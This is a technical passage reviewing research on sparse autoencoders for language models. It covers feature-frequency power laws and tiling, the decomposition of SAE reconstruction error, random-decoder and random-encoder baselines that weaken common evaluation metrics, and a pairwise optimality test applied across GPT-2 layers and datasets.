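The sign of α determines whether tiling is a danger. In the allocation model, a few common manifolds take most of the latents when α exceeds β, which was about 0.05 for the hollow spheres that absorbed the most latents. An α of 0.5 is far above that, but a negative α can never exceed β. The table shows the model's results for an SAE with a million latents and β = 0.05.

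| | Slope −0.74 | Slope −0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| α as the paper reads the slope | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Features found | about 2,600 | about 5,400 |
| α under the paper's definition | −0.26 | −0.43 |
| Features found, if the network has that many | about 295,000 | about 457,000 |

A negative α removes the danger of heavy tiling but leaves Peng and colleagues' recovery guarantee with no features to cover. The guarantee requires a feature's frequency p_i to be at least C times the total frequency of the features beyond rank m. Suppose the slope is −0.7 and a million features exist, with 100 active on an average input. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the features beyond rank m contribute about 46 of those 100. The most common feature has a frequency of about 0.48, so no feature meets the requirement unless C is around 0.01 or less. Even with C = 1, the most common feature would not qualify until the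 SAE had about 984,000 latents.

The slopes also provide little information about M. We again assume that 100 features are active on average, and that the power law holds from the first rank. Because no frequency can exceed 1, a slope of −0.57 requires at least 6,600 features and a slope of −0.74 requires at least 310,000. These are only lower bounds, and a modest change in the slope shifts them by a factor of almost 50.

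### Latent frequencies are not feature frequencies

This analysis treats latents as features, which Michaud and colleagues doubt. Absorption makes a general latent fire less often than its feature, and a latent for a combination of features fires less often than any of them. Tiling divides one common feature among many rarer latents. The true feature frequencies could therefore fall more steeply than the latent frequencies, and α could be positive after all.

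The paper's reading of the slope is inconsistent with its model, because the tiling predicted at that slope would make the curve much flatter. At the best allocation, p_i/n_i is proportional to n_i^β, where n_i is the number of latents on feature i. If those latents share the feature's inputs equally, each fires with a frequency proportional to p_i/n_i. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.74, the most common feature would take about 7,600 of 16,000 latents, and all the latents' frequencies would lie within a factor of about 1.6. The measured frequencies fall 30-fold between ranks 100 and 10,000, so if α is 0.74, these SAEs are not tiling as the model predicts. Tiling could give a steeper curve on manifolds where some patches are much more common than others.

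Loss curves provide separate evidence for a positive α. If frequencies fell with a slope of −0.7 and all features were equally large, each doubling of the width would lower the error by 1.23 times as much as the previous doubling, until no features were left to learn. Measured error instead follows a power law towards a floor, so each doubling helps less than the one before. In the allocation model, this requires frequencies to fall faster than 1/i. The evidence isn't conclusive, because later doublings could also help less if rarer features were smaller or harder to learn.

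Michaud and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate α without SAEs. If the features are the pieces of knowledge a network learns in order of usefulness, language models should improve with size as a power law whose exponent equals α. Two well-known studies put that exponent at 0.07 and 0.34. With β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide would then find 9.6 or 6.1 times as many features, so the waste ranges from negligible to moderate. Michaud and colleagues call this estimate highly speculative, and networks with strong superposition can follow a power law whatever their feature frequencies are.

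### Looking for tiling

No one has measured β on a real network, but heavy tiling should be detectable in the decoder. If many latents cover one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions must be close together, so each should have a neighbour with a cosine similarity close to 1.

Michaud and colleagues computed every latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, the researchers found that each of these latents had a dead nearest neighbour, meaning one that never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. Perhaps the SAE began to tile a manifold of characters and then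 shut down latents that had come too close together, but the researchers had no firm explanation.

In an L1 SAE on the image network Inception-v1, by contrast, a meaningful share of the 7,680 latents had a very close neighbour. These could be tiles or duplicates of the same latent, as an L1 penalty does little to discourage duplication.

The Gemma result is evidence against fine tiling of circles and other simple curves, but it is much weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions. On a circle, neighbouring latents exceed a similarity of 0.97 once there are about 26 of them. In eight dimensions, even 10,000 random directions typically have their nearest neighbour about 20 degrees away, a similarity of 0.94, and evenly spread directions would be further apart. Spheres of six to eight dimensions absorbed the most latents on artificial data, so the test is weakest for the shapes where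 tiling would use the most latents.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

An SAE's error, which interpretability researchers call "dark matter", might contain rare features that the SAE has too few latents to represent, or structure that the sparse feature model does not describe. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

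They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation vector:

x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

Bx is the linear error and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Bx accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. It did more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but a correction for that alone would point along x, and Bx had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x.

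In the middle layers of Gemma, the linear error shrank as SAEs of similar L0 got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the total variance. The same held for individual tokens, and large SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones. In other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, though fewer SAEs were available there.

Engels and colleagues explain this by adding a dense component to the sparse feature model, which could be noise or features that no small set of directions captures. The error then has three sources:

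error = missing features + dense component + mistakes the SAE introduces

Missing features would be linearly predictable if they lay in directions that the learned features hardly use. A wider SAE misses fewer features, so the linear error shrinks. On this account, the nonlinear error consists mainly of the SAE's own mistakes. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain at any width, as it would if the activations had a dense component.

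However, missing features can look nonlinear. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs 80% of the variance, and the missing features make up the other 20%, spread evenly over the same dimensions and uncorrelated with the rest. The best linear prediction of the missing part is 0.2x, which leaves 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the total variance unpredicted. Four fifths of the error would therefore count as nonlinear, even though all of it comes from ordinary features.

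Engels and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested their method on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. With no noise, the apparent nonlinear error rose and then fell as they removed features, as the formula ρ(1 − ρ) predicts when a share ρ of the variance is missing. The method worked much better on artificial activations built from a trained SAE's latents, where its estimates of the dense component and of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise the researchers had added. They reasonably regard random directions as a poor model of real activations, but the split still depends on how the features are arranged.

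Missing features alone would not explain why the nonlinear error stays constant, since ρ(1 − ρ) falls as ρ drops below one half. A tight limit on active latents might explain it, because the nonlinear error shrank as L0 rose, and a wider SAE with the same L0 does not use more latents on an input.

Several experiments suggest that the two kinds of error differ, but only slightly. New SAEs trained separately on each part of one SAE's error left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained. Latents learned from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable than those learned from the nonlinear error. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A better search for the code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so the one-step encoder is probably not the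 main cause of that error.

Another test measured how well a linear function of an activation vector x predicts its squared length, ‖x‖². The prediction is exact if features are perpendicular, independent and either off or at a fixed strength. For real activations it was almost perfect. This is weak support for the sparse feature model, although the paper presents it as reassuring, because any vectors that vary a little around a large average have a squared length that is nearly linear in x, whether or not they contain sparse features.

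Later work gives the clearest sign that rare features account for some of the error. In tests on Gemma-2-9b, *Resurrecting the Salmon* found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope SAEs, and that a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect both results if part of Gemma Scope's linear error consists of clinical features it never learned. They do not settle what causes the floor, which Shi and colleagues consider an open question. Shi and colleagues also point out that curved manifolds alone do not imply a floor, since more latents can always approximate a curve more finely.

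The size of the unexplained part also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. When a single direction holds nearly all the variance, an SAE can explain almost all of the total and still have a large error in the other directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined models with such a direction. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% with 64 active latents.

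### Autoencoders with random parts

Explained variance is only one of the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs on language models. Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed good reconstruction with poor recovery, asked how well an SAE scores if training cannot find the features. They built three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
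- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and fixed. Training adjusts each latent's threshold and the decoder.

The ordinary and handicapped SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. The probing score is the accuracy of detecting a labelled concept from one latent, where guessing gives 0.5.

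| | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

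The editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some latents' values on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit of the country attribute makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others.

The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These Gemma results use the best baseline for each test, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three tests. In the paper's significance tests, trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20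 of 30 for editing.

The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that changes nothing preserves every other attribute and so should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained no variance and probed at chance but still scored 0.485. On Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline and the frozen-decoder SAE only 0.05 above it. On Llama, even the trained SAE scores only 0.03 above it, so the test can hardly distinguish any SAE from one that does nothing.

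The soft-frozen decoder's results are harder to explain away, because its directions were mostly random and it still nearly matched full training on interpretability and matched it on editing. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also change little during training. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to where they started.

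### What the baselines test

An SAE with a frozen random decoder cannot recover feature directions, but it may still recover feature activations. Its encoder is trained, so a latent could fire on exactly the right inputs even though its decoder direction is meaningless. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly latents fire. High scores for these baselines therefore show that the two metrics cannot detect wrong decoder directions, but they do not show whether the encoder found real features.

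The frozen encoder is a better control for those metrics, because its latents respond to random projections of the activations. It did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. But its probing accuracy on Gemma was 0.64, probably because some of its 73,728 random latents will track any given concept fairly well.

A soft-frozen direction is also less random than it sounds. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions starts with a similarity of about 0.1 to a given feature, and a 37-degree turn can raise that to about 0.68. That is below the usual cut-offs for recovery, but the direction then captures a substantial component of the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of some direction reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10^−315, which rules out close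 recovery but not partial recovery.

Agreement between training runs is evidence that full training moves directions further than this. If two soft-frozen latents from different runs both turned towards the same feature, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.5, because their random parts would differ. But ordinary SAEs on Pythia shared 42% of their latents across runs at a similarity threshold of 0.7, so those latents must have moved well away from their random starts.

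The frozen baselines weaken the common argument that good scores on these tests show that an SAE's latents are the network's features. They do not show that trained SAEs failed to find features, since two dictionaries can get similar scores even if only one is right. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs", and recommend reporting the gap between every new SAE design and the baselines.

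Other random controls gave similar results on some tasks but not others. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested whether a few SAE latents can reproduce a subspace that controls a model's answers. On RAVEL, random sets of latents could do well enough that success was not evidence that the choice of latents mattered. On multiple-choice questions, the choice mattered at some layers.

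Another control randomizes the network instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) for the finding that SAEs yield features even from an untrained network. Interpretable latents can therefore reflect structure in the text. The low agreement between seeds on a random GPT-2, reported earlier, suggests that features from a random network are harder to reproduce.

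### A test against the training objective

Under Dorrell's optimality conditions, no latent should fire only when another does. This also gives a test that needs neither true features nor labelled concepts. An SAE that violates the conditions is not optimal for the data.

The SAE that passed on all 14 million pairs was an L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on web text. To test whether the condition could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to activations from other layers.

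| Layer | Variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involved one latent that normally fires on some tokens near the start of a text. At layer 6 it fired on every early token, so other latents that fire only on early tokens became its "children".

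Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. Violating pairs appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. On French Wikipedia, a latent that normally responds to foreign words inside English text fired so widely that a latent for "as" or "like" never fired without it. On the original web text, latents like the second had fired almost entirely without the first. In Python code, a latent that had responded to islands and beaches fired only when a latent for stray spaces also fired.

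Dorrell also tested whether the SAE left patterns in its error that an optimal dictionary would have captured. The SAE passed comfortably on web text and on all three Wikipedias. On code it failed narrowly, and a much smaller SAE with 768 latents failed clearly. The errors on code ranged from indentation to fragments of variable names, so the SAE lacked directions that would have been useful there.

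The pairwise test is a less sensitive warning sign than reconstruction error. At layer 7 the unexplained variance had doubled but there were no violations, and layer 10 had the worst reconstruction but only three violations. This is partly because a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. The search over larger groups of latents covered only 25 target latents per dataset.

The test identifies which latents have changed their relationship to each other, and therefore which descriptions no longer fit. A researcher who labelled the island latent on web text and then used it to interpret Python code would be wrong about what it detects. On the training data, though, passing the test only shows that the latents are consistent with the objective.
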